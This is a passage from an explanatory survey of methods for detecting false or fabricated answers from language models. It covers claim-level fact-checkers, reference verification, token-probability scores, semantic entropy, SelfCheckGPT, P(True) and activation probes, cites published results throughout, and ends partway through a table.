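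DeepFact-Eval may have had an advantage on this test, because the specialists settled the labels partly by reviewing its earlier verdicts. But it also agreed with most of the labels in two datasets that other researchers built: 84.6% in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench. Its accuracy on the original test rose to 87.2% when it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1.

VeriScore does much better on simpler material. Two researchers in Amatya's group independently labelled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted. Where the two agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so a "supported" verdict was far more reliable than an "unsupported" one.

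An average score can hide weak performance on the claims that users care about most. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested six models on 1,913 claims from answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Their scores also fell when they had to find the relevant passage in a longer source or among several sources. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that language models used as fact-checkers had particular trouble with factual statements and underrepresented languages.

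Checking an answer usually costs more than writing it. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test built from machine-written misinformation, estimates that GPT-5.4 wrote an article for 1.24 cents and that checking it cost 16.87 cents, nearly two thirds of which went to web searches. For the cheapest writing models, checking cost more than 100 times as much as writing. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each, and then trained smaller models to do the same work. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reduced the average time per answer from about 104 seconds to 23, mostly by extracting and judging claims faster. At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost $232 for a report with 200 claims, which could be reasonable for a medical guideline but not for ordinary chatbot answers.

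### Checking references

A reference needs two separate checks. The first is whether the cited work exists, and the second is whether it supports the claim.

For the first check, a program looks up the reference's title, authors and year in a catalogue such as PubMed. Testing whether its identification number works isn't enough. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references in published biomedical papers. These references had plausible titles and authors, but their identification numbers belonged to unrelated papers. In one paper on urinary-diversion surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

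Fabricated references are hard to spot from their wording. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that a model combines authors, journals or conferences, and technical terms that are common in a field, and that the rigid format of references is easy to copy. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites a study by Walters and Wilder in which fabricated references often combined real authors with invented titles. Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated.

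*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o suggested 274,000 references for 10,000 papers without searching the web. Only 40 to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the 10% most cited papers in their fields. The 2026 paper also reports that models still fabricate references when they can search the web.

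A failed lookup is strong evidence of fabrication only if the catalogue should contain the work. A recent medical article should be in PubMed, but an old book or a local government report may not be. The program should also distinguish an invented work from a real one cited with the wrong page number, because a wrong page number only has to be corrected.

The second check, whether the cited work supports the claim, requires the work's text, which the detector can treat like any supplied document. A work that exists may still not support the claim. On ALCE, an older test of answers with citations, even the best systems provided complete supporting citations for only about half of the answers, according to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026). The presence of a citation also does little to distinguish supported sentences from unsupported ones. Min and colleagues found citations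 on 36.0% of PerplexityAI's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

A claim can pass both checks and still be false. Huang and colleagues point out that the cited work may be outdated or disputed, or that the writer may have picked it because it was the only study that agreed with the claim.

### Grading models without sources

A simpler option is to give a second language model the question and the answer, with no search or reference answer, and ask whether the answer is true. The verdict then relies on what that model learned in training. This can be useful on familiar subjects, where the training data is likely to have covered the facts, but it adds no evidence from outside the two models.

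Min and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT as the grader. The table shows the share of facts in each system's biographies that ChatGPT accepted, with and without Wikipedia passages to check against.

| System that wrote the biographies | Human score | ChatGPT without sources | ChatGPT with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

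Without sources, the grader overrated its own model by almost 32 points and InstructGPT, another OpenAI model, by almost 40. It ranked PerplexityAI last, although PerplexityAI was the most accurate. When given Wikipedia passages, the grader ranked the models in the correct order.

This would happen if the grader had learned many of the same falsehoods as the models it graded, but the grader may also have tended to accept whatever sounded plausible. Today's models answer factual questions much more accurately than the ChatGPT of 2023, so the size of the error is probably out of date. But models still learn from much of the same public text, and a grader that has learned the myth that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will approve an answer that repeats it.

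A grader model can miss a false answer because it makes the same error as the model it is grading. If a model gives 100 false answers and the grader shares the error in 60 of them, the grader's recall is at most 40%. Asking the grader again won't help, nor will adding a second grader that makes the same errors. The problem is most severe when a model grades its own answers, since any error behind an answer can also affect the grade.

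### Errors in splitting, searching and judging

Errors can arise when an answer is split into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned a statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last were false, the precision would be 75%, even though the sentence's main point was wrong. SAFE also extracted claims that nobody needs to check, such as "3.2 is a number."

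Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. However, to save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which might have removed some of the claims the raters disliked. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers, they got identical lists for fewer than half of them. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov warn against directly comparing claim-level scores from different ways of splitting the text.

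Splitting sentences can also lose the relationship between two facts. One answer stated that winning a karate championship in 1968 "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A search might confirm both the win and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other. Wang and colleagues try to avoid this by splitting only complicated sentences and keeping the full sentence available to the checker. If the program can't determine whether part of a sentence is true, it rewrites that part as a fuller claim and searches again.

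Even a well-written claim can be a poor search query. When Song's annotators checked VeriScore's search results, only 35.6% of the top results and 13.3% of the last ones supported or contradicted the claim. The choice of source also affects the result. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the Wikipedia article about each person, the precision of the longer biographies fell by about 20 points. The articles supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The biographies were the same, so the fall reflects the evidence available to the checker.

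Many checkers treat a lack of evidence as evidence that a claim is false. Song's annotators judged 320 claims using search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undetermined. VeriScore labels both contradicted and undetermined claims "unsupported", so only about 6% of the claims under that label conflicted with the search results.

In Min and colleagues' study, annotators rejected the claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* because his Wikipedia page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. A missing detail is stronger evidence against a claim when the source should contain it. A full cast list that omits an actor is good evidence against a claimed role, but a short biography has little reason to mention a childhood fear, so its omission is almost no evidence against the claim.

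Sources can also conflict, sometimes on a single page. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page whose table correctly listed one award for the film *Kick*, while the text mentioned several. VeriScore's rules treat such a conflict as undetermined, which avoids picking a side at random, but a person could often resolve it by checking where each statement came from.

Some conflicts disappear once the claim has a date. "The company has 5,000 employees" may have been true in 2023 and false in 2026, and an old page can still support it. Niwa and colleagues therefore labelled their claims as of a fixed reference time. A checker could do the same by adding a date to the claim and preferring sources from around that time, though the newest page is not always the most accurate.

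Agreement between several pages can be misleading if they all copied the same error. Suppose ten websites each have a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion, but if nine copied the tenth, it is one in ten. A checker that counts pages can't tell these situations apart unless it traces the claim to its origin. In the *Kick* example, Wikipedia cited a news article for the extra awards, but the article didn't support the claim.

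Min and colleagues found that PerplexityAI often copied from its search results. If a chatbot copies a false statement from a web page and its checker finds the same page, the checker will mark the statement as supported. A useful precaution is to check the claim without the pages the chatbot used or obvious copies of them.

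## Measuring the model's uncertainty from its outputs

A model that has learned a fact well usually gives the right answer a high probability and repeats it when asked again. If it hasn't learned the fact well, it still answers, but it often spreads the probability over several alternatives. A detector can measure that spread from token probabilities or from repeated answers to the same question.

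### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the mean log-probability. For a question *x* and an answer with *n* tokens *y<sub>1</sub>* to *y<sub>n</sub>*, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *y<sub>&lt;t</sub>* stands for the tokens before token *t*. The score is 0 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it falls as the probabilities fall. Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative of this score, so the two rank answers in the same way. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring badly just because they have more tokens, though many uncertainty scores still correlate with length.

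The mean log-probability mixes doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Suppose a model always names Paris as the capital of France but starts its answer with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 30% of the time and "The capital" 30% of the time. The one-word answer "Paris" then scores ln 0.4, or −0.92. Now suppose the model dates a novel to 1813 with a probability of 40%, to 1811 with 30% and to 1815 with 30%. If each year is one token, "1813" also scores −0.92, although the model is now uncertain about the fact rather than the wording.

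Averaging can also hide the model's uncertainty about the one word that matters. If a model writes "Pride and Prejudice was published in 1811" and gives the wrong year a probability of 0.3 and the other six words 0.99 each, the mean log-probability is −0.18, the same as if every word had a probability of about 0.83.

One remedy is to look at the least probable token as well as the average. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, trained a classifier on four features:

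- the lowest token probability in the answer
- the average token probability
- the largest gap between the most probable token at any point and the token that the answer used
- the smallest gap, at any point, between the most and least probable tokens in the vocabulary

A second model computed the probabilities from the finished answer, so the method also works on answers from models whose own probabilities are unavailable.

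Quevedo and colleagues trained their classifier on 10% of HaluEval and tested it on the rest. Its best accuracies were 98% on summaries, 95% on question answering and 66% on dialogue, against a majority baseline of 50%. But accuracy on summaries reached 99% when they left the article being summarised out of the classifier's input, so the classifier could not have been checking whether the summary was faithful. They looked for a mistake in their code, found none, and suspect a pattern in how HaluEval's examples were written. The near-perfect score of the surface-wording baseline in *PARALLAX* supports that suspicion.

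The classifier did worse on other tests. On HaluEval's general user queries, it reached 81% accuracy but an F1 of only 1%, because it gave nearly every answer the same label. On True-False, a collection of single statements about subjects such as cities, animals and inventions, it did worse than an existing baseline. The researchers call this a major weakness.

A more recent classifier adds word counts from the question and the answer to a longer list of probability statistics. Eliseev and Maksimova (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, report an AUROC of 0.88 on about 68,000 answers by Mistral 7B, with the probability statistics contributing more than the word counts. The test was probably easier than ordinary use. They started with 21 answers per prompt and kept at most four, including those with the highest and lowest values of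 a risk score based on token probabilities. This removed most of the answers with middling scores, which made the rest easier to separate by token probabilities. The labels also contain errors, because they came from a grading model's score combined with a measure of similarity to a reference answer.

How often a phrase appears in the training data could also help detect false answers, since a model is more likely to be right about things that appear there often. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with RedPajama, a model family whose training text is public. The study indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of that text and counted how often phrases from each question and answer appeared. For open questions, the frequency of phrases in the question had an AUROC of about 0.6, and log-probability was always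 better. The table shows the accuracy of small decision trees on test sets with equal numbers of true and false answers.

| Question set | Log-probability alone | With phrase frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA (the answer is in a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is uncertain. A simple threshold on log-probability did better there than the tree, reaching 64.2%, and results varied by several points or more between repeated runs. The labels also came from exact match, which marks many correct answers as wrong. The other gains are under two points, and few developers publish the training data needed to compute the counts.

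### Semantic entropy

To separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording, semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before it measures how much they vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, compute it as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
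2. Put two answers in the same group if an entailment model or a general language model finds that each implies the other in the context of the question.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities are hidden, use each group's share of the answers instead.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

If group *c* has probability *p<sub>c</sub>*, the entropy is

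$$H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when *Pride and Prejudice* came out. Six answers give 1813, three give 1811 and one gives 1815. Using the groups' shares, the entropy is

$$H=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. The maximum for ten samples is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which occurs when every answer has a different meaning.

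Now suppose the model answers the knuckle-cracking question ten times and warns of arthritis every time, in different words. All ten answers fall into one group with *p* = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Without grouping, they would count as ten different answers and the entropy would be 2.30 nats. Grouping keeps differences in wording from raising the entropy, but the score doesn't reveal that the answer is false, because ten true answers with the same meaning would also score 0.

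Semantic entropy also measures uncertainty about the question as a whole, so every answer to a question gets the same score. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, "1813" and "1815" both score 0.90, although only "1813" is correct.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of question: trivia, life sciences, Google searches, general knowledge questions from SQuAD without their passages, and elementary maths problems. Six models answered 400 questions of each kind in full sentences. For each question, the researchers took one answer at a low temperature, had GPT-4 label it right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and computed the entropy from ten further answers.

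Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.691, so the grouping added about 0.1. P(True), in which the model rates its own answer, scored 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.687. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

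The grouping step can fail. Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service. Both were correct, but because the year doesn't imply the exact date, the program put them in separate groups, which made the entropy too high. Whether such a difference matters depends on what the user wants to know.

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The researchers explicitly exclude systematic errors of reasoning and errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception. They write that the method "does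 not guarantee factuality".

The AUROC of 0.790 covers every kind of wrong answer, including kinds that semantic entropy can't detect, so it should underestimate how well the method detects confabulations. The researchers take the good overall result as a sign that confabulations made up a large part of the errors. For a user who wants to detect all false answers, 0.790 is more relevant than a figure for confabulations alone, as long as the user's model makes a similar mix of errors.

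### SelfCheckGPT and P(True)

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also samples several answers to the same question, but it compares them with the answer being tested. In one version, an entailment model scores how strongly each sample contradicts a sentence of that answer, and the average is the warning score. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, four of the ten samples contradict "1813", seven contradict "1811" and nine contradict "1815". SelfCheckGPT would therefore rate "1815" the most suspect, whereas semantic entropy gives all three the same score. If the model gives the same false answer all ten times, no sample contradicts it, so SelfCheckGPT doesn't flag it either.

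One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word of an answer appears in the samples and treats rare words as a warning sign. This takes little compute but may flag an unusual paraphrase. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on entailment scores between the answers and between the question and each answer. The scores involving the question can show that an answer doesn't address it, which can't be detected from agreement between samples alone.

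Agreement between samples isn't always better than token probabilities. Quevedo and colleagues compared their four-feature classifier with published SelfCheckGPT results on sentences that six models had written to continue Wikipedia articles. The classifier did better on sentences from four of the models and slightly worse on those from the other two. It had the advantages of training on labelled sentences from the same collection and of being scored here with the best of seven evaluator models in each case.

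Kadavath and colleagues proposed P(True) in 2022 as a way to have a model judge its own answer. The prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options "True" and "False", and the score is the probability that the model gives to "True". Farquhar and colleagues used a fuller prompt that first listed several other answers from the same model as brainstormed ideas and included up to 20 solved examples where there was room.

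Unlike the sampling methods, P(True) doesn't depend on the answers disagreeing. A model could in principle give the same false answer every time and still assign a low probability to "True" when asked about it. But a model that grades its own answer can also rate a false answer as true because of the same error that produced it. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

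### False answers that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question again. They took each model's most probable answer to a question, then sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others had the same meaning as the first, they called the error self-consistent. If any of the 15 had a different meaning, they called it inconsistent.

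They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. For example, if a larger model makes 100 inconsistent errors instead of 300 but still makes 50 self-consistent ones, the self-consistent share rises from 14% to 33%. The recall of a sampling method that caught every inconsistent error and nothing else would fall from 86% to 67%, even though the larger model makes fewer errors.

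Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used two test sets, which mixed true answers with either self-consistent or inconsistent errors. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
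| Mean log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, in which the samples agree and the entropy is therefore close to zero. True answers sometimes vary and so have higher entropy, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. The other two rows are more informative because the definition doesn't involve token probabilities or self-ratings. Both detectors did worse on self-consistent errors with every model and question set. P(True) remained the most useful, with an average AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.56 for mean log-probability.

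A second model may help catch errors that one model repeats, because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a question, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave that answer too in only 9.6% of cases. The Llama model is five times larger, so two models of similar size might share more errors.

A model can also give a false answer with high certainty when it is able to produce the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked them in different contexts. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, the prompt described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test, and included a few spelling mistakes. The model then answered some of the questions incorrectly.

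The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the "certain" side of the threshold. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range, 9% to 43%, for errors of this kind across several models, prompts and measures of certainty.

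These percentages don't show how often chatbots give confident false answers in ordinary use. They leave out every question the model couldn't answer in the first place, and Simhi and colleagues designed the prompts to cause errors. But the errors don't appear to be noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the sets of high-probability errors in the two contexts had an overlap of 27%, against under 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. (The measure divides the errors that both sets share by the errors in either.)

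When a model is certain of a wrong answer but answers correctly when the question stands alone, asking again without the surrounding conversation may expose the mistake. A self-consistent error needs a different check, because a model that has learned a misconception will probably give the same false answer when the question is rephrased.

### Why low entropy is still useful

A detector that misses errors the model repeats across samples can still help someone decide which answers to check first. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On 600 of them its samples all agree, and 5% of those answers are false. On the other 400 its samples disagree, and half of the answers are false. Checking only the 400 uncertain answers would find 200 of the 230 errors.

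Suppose the detector gives all the uncertain answers one score and all the consistent answers a lower one. The AUROC is then 0.80 for the whole set, 0.87 for the 200 inconsistent errors and 0.37 for the 30 self-consistent ones. These invented numbers come close to the published results, so the 0.790 in Farquhar's study and the scores below 0.5 in Tan's do not conflict. The overall figure is high because most errors in the example are inconsistent. It would fall if a better model stopped making those errors but still made the self-consistent ones.

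The experiments on confident errors also support this use. Simhi and colleagues found that correct answers had higher certainty than false ones overall, although many false answers had high certainty and many correct ones had low certainty. *HACK* found the same pattern.

Agreement between samples can also indicate accuracy. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They found that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are usually well calibrated by this measure. For example, among questions where 70% of the samples agree, the most common answer is right about 70% of the time.

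Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose it is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60%. Lowering the probability of all its favoured answers on those questions would improve its predictions of the training text, and training tends to make simple improvements of this kind. This works only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give a "Paris" type of answer. They prove parts of this argument and support the rest with experiments on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

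In the same experiments, calibration failed after models were trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, and also when the model was asked to reason step by step before answering. Most chatbots have had this kind of training, so a user can't assume that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right. The order of the scores can still be useful when the percentages are wrong. The six models in Farquhar's main experiment were all tuned to follow instructions or to chat, and semantic entropy still ranked their answers fairly well.

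Even a perfectly calibrated model would give some false answers repeatedly. If it is 95% confident in its most common answer to each question in a group, 5% of those answers are false. Low entropy can justify checking an answer later or less thoroughly, provided someone has measured how often that model's low-entropy answers are wrong on that task.

### Samples, temperature and cost

With too few samples, an unstable answer can look stable. If a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, three samples will all give that answer 51% of the time, but ten samples will all give it only 11% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues chose ten samples after comparing different sample sizes.

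Urlana and colleagues found that fewer samples can be enough for a trained classifier. They tested theirs with three, five and ten samples on answers from six models and a mixture of them, for two sets of questions. Changing the number of samples never changed the AUROC by more than 0.02, while the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.89 depending on the model and the questions.

Temperature affects how much the samples vary. Sampling at a temperature *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the three dates for *Pride and Prejudice* are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so the entropy is close to zero even for questions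 whose answers would vary widely at a temperature of 1.

Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, as did Nakkiran and colleagues, while Tan and colleagues used 0.5. Farquhar's group didn't find their method very sensitive to the details of sampling, but a threshold chosen at one temperature may not suit another. The number of self-consistent errors also depends on the temperature, because some answers that agree at 0.5 would differ at 1.

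Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person rarely mean exactly the same thing. One may start with the family and another with the career, even when the model is equally sure of both. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 split each biography into claims and write six questions for each claim. For the claim "She was born in Warsaw", one question might be "Where was Marie Curie born?" GPT-4 then answered each question three times. For each question, the researchers computed the entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, then averaged the entropy over the six questions.

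The researchers tested this method on 150 claims from biographies of 21 little-known people, 45 of which were false. The method had a higher AUROC than a version of P(True) and than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from poorly chosen questions, which sometimes missed the obvious point of a claim. GPT-4 also refused to answer some questions. Ten identical refusals would have an entropy of zero, so the researchers set the entropy to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained a word or phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

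This procedure takes a lot of computation. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, the model must generate 18 new answers for each claim, or 126 for a biography with seven claims, not counting the calls needed to extract claims, write questions and compare answers. A short question takes less computation but still needs ten extra answers. Grouping ten answers takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison runs in both directions.

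Token probabilities take almost no extra computation if the provider supplies them, because the model computes them anyway. The simple form of P(True) takes one more short request. Probes can predict semantic entropy from the model's activations without repeated sampling, but they need access to those activations.

If a provider hides token probabilities, a user can still group sampled answers by meaning and count the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy computed from these counts performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities. SelfCheckGPT's comparisons between answers also need only text. To estimate P(True), a user can ask the model ten times for a yes-or-no verdict on an answer and take the share of "yes" replies.

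The mean log-probability has no such substitute. A second model can compute token probabilities for the finished text, as in Quevedo's classifier, but these probabilities measure how predictable the answer is to the second model, not how certain the first model was.

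## Reading the model's internal activations

Token probabilities and sampled answers show only the end of a model's computation. Someone with a running copy of the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and produces lists of 4,096 numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists to predict something about the text, such as whether a statement is false.

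### From activations to a probability

A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the weighted numbers and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose there are only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and *b* is −0.5. The weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1, and adding *b* gives 0.6. The probability that the statement is false is then σ(0.6), or about 0.65.

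Building a probe takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token position.
2. Run statements or answers with known labels through the model and record the activations there.
3. Adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the false items and low for the true ones.
4. Test the probe on new items, preferably from another subject or dataset.

The token's position matters because information flows only forwards through the text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give the example "The earth is round". The activations at "The" can't contain anything about the rest of the sentence, while those at "round" can reflect all of it. Many probes therefore use a token at or near the end. The best layer varies but is often between the middle and the end of the model, because the earliest layers mostly process individual words and the last ones prepare the next word.

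### SAPLMA and the negation test

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built SAPLMA, an early detector of this kind that uses a small neural network instead of a linear probe. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they took true statements from a table and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so facts seen in training couldn't help it.

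With Llama 2 7B, the average accuracy was 83%, ranging from 69% for elements to 92% for cities. With OPT-6.7b, an older model, it was 71%. About half the statements were true. The same classifier reached only 54% with embeddings from BERT, a much smaller language model, so obvious differences in wording probably don't explain the result.

SAPLMA was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written itself, which is closer to how a detector would be used. Its accuracy on 245 such sentences was 64% with the best layer. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

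Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got similarly good results. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and used these to test probes trained only on statements without the negation. The table shows the range of accuracies over three layers.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after broader training |
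|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes did only slightly better than guessing even after the broader training, which included the original version of every test statement and negated statements from the other topic.

The probes' accuracy on negated scientific facts was 37%, which is worse than chance, although people often summarise this result as a fall to chance. The probes would usually give the wrong label if "not" had too little effect on their output. For example, a probe that responded to how well "earth", "orbit" and "sun" go together would label both sentences true. A probe with 82% accuracy on the original statements would have 18% accuracy on the negations if it gave every negation the same label as its original.

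Better training data seems to fix much of this. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that a linear classifier trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic also worked on both kinds of statement about other topics. A classifier trained only on affirmative statements failed on negations, as Levinstein and Herrmann's had. The paper's proposed detector distinguished simple true statements from simple false ones with 94% accuracy.

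*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that a probe's success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe's design. The probes were trained on affirmative statements and tested on negations in Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. However, the paper counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, and a useful detector needs a much higher score.

### Replacing repeated answers with one pass

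A probe can also learn to predict the model's uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) samples several answers to each training question and computes their semantic entropy. It then labels each question "high" or "low" and trains a linear probe to predict that label from the model's activations. For a new question, the probe needs only the activations from a single pass through the model. These can come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

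The sampling happens only during training, and nobody has to know the correct answers, because the labels come from disagreement among the model's own sampled answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the probe is somewhat less accurate than the method it replaces. Like semantic entropy, the probe misses false answers that the model gives every time.

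### Probes that recognise the task

A probe can do well on a benchmark by detecting something other than false answers. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines several detectors on Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth, which mixes question answering, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. One detector, ReDeEP, combines measures of how much the model attends to the source document and how much its stored knowledge changes the result. The paper compares the detectors with a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

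| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 |
| ReDeEP, by token | 0.733 |
| ReDeEP, by chunk of text | 0.746 |

The published results imply that 123 of the 226 answers with a hallucination were business descriptions, compared with only 27 of the 224 without one. This difference is why the rule does so well.

A probe could easily learn the same rule, since the prompts for business descriptions contain data in a distinctive format. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect that format from the activations, and it achieved an AUROC of 1.0. On each task separately, ReDeEP's AUROC fell to 0.64 for questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for business descriptions. Linear probes did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69, so the activations contained some information beyond the type of task.

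That information didn't carry over to other data. Five detectors that the researchers trained or tuned on RAGTruth had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD. Linear probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) also found that detectors transferred poorly between benchmarks, although training on a second benchmark sometimes helped.

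### What geometric measures respond to

Some detectors need no training and instead compute a statistic from the shape of the activations. The hidden score treats the activations of an answer's tokens as points in space and measures how widely they spread. Matrix entropy also measures spread, and the attention score measures how strongly each token attends to itself. High values are supposed to indicate hallucination.

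Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested this by changing one property of an answer at a time. They started from correct answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word appears in a list. One answer was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They changed the number, added a word such as "probably", paired the answer with a different question, repeated it with inconsistent numbers, or cut it short. Llama 3.1 8B processed each version as though it had generated the text. The table shows AUROCs for the most severe changes, with all three subjects combined and the best layer chosen for each figure.

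| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
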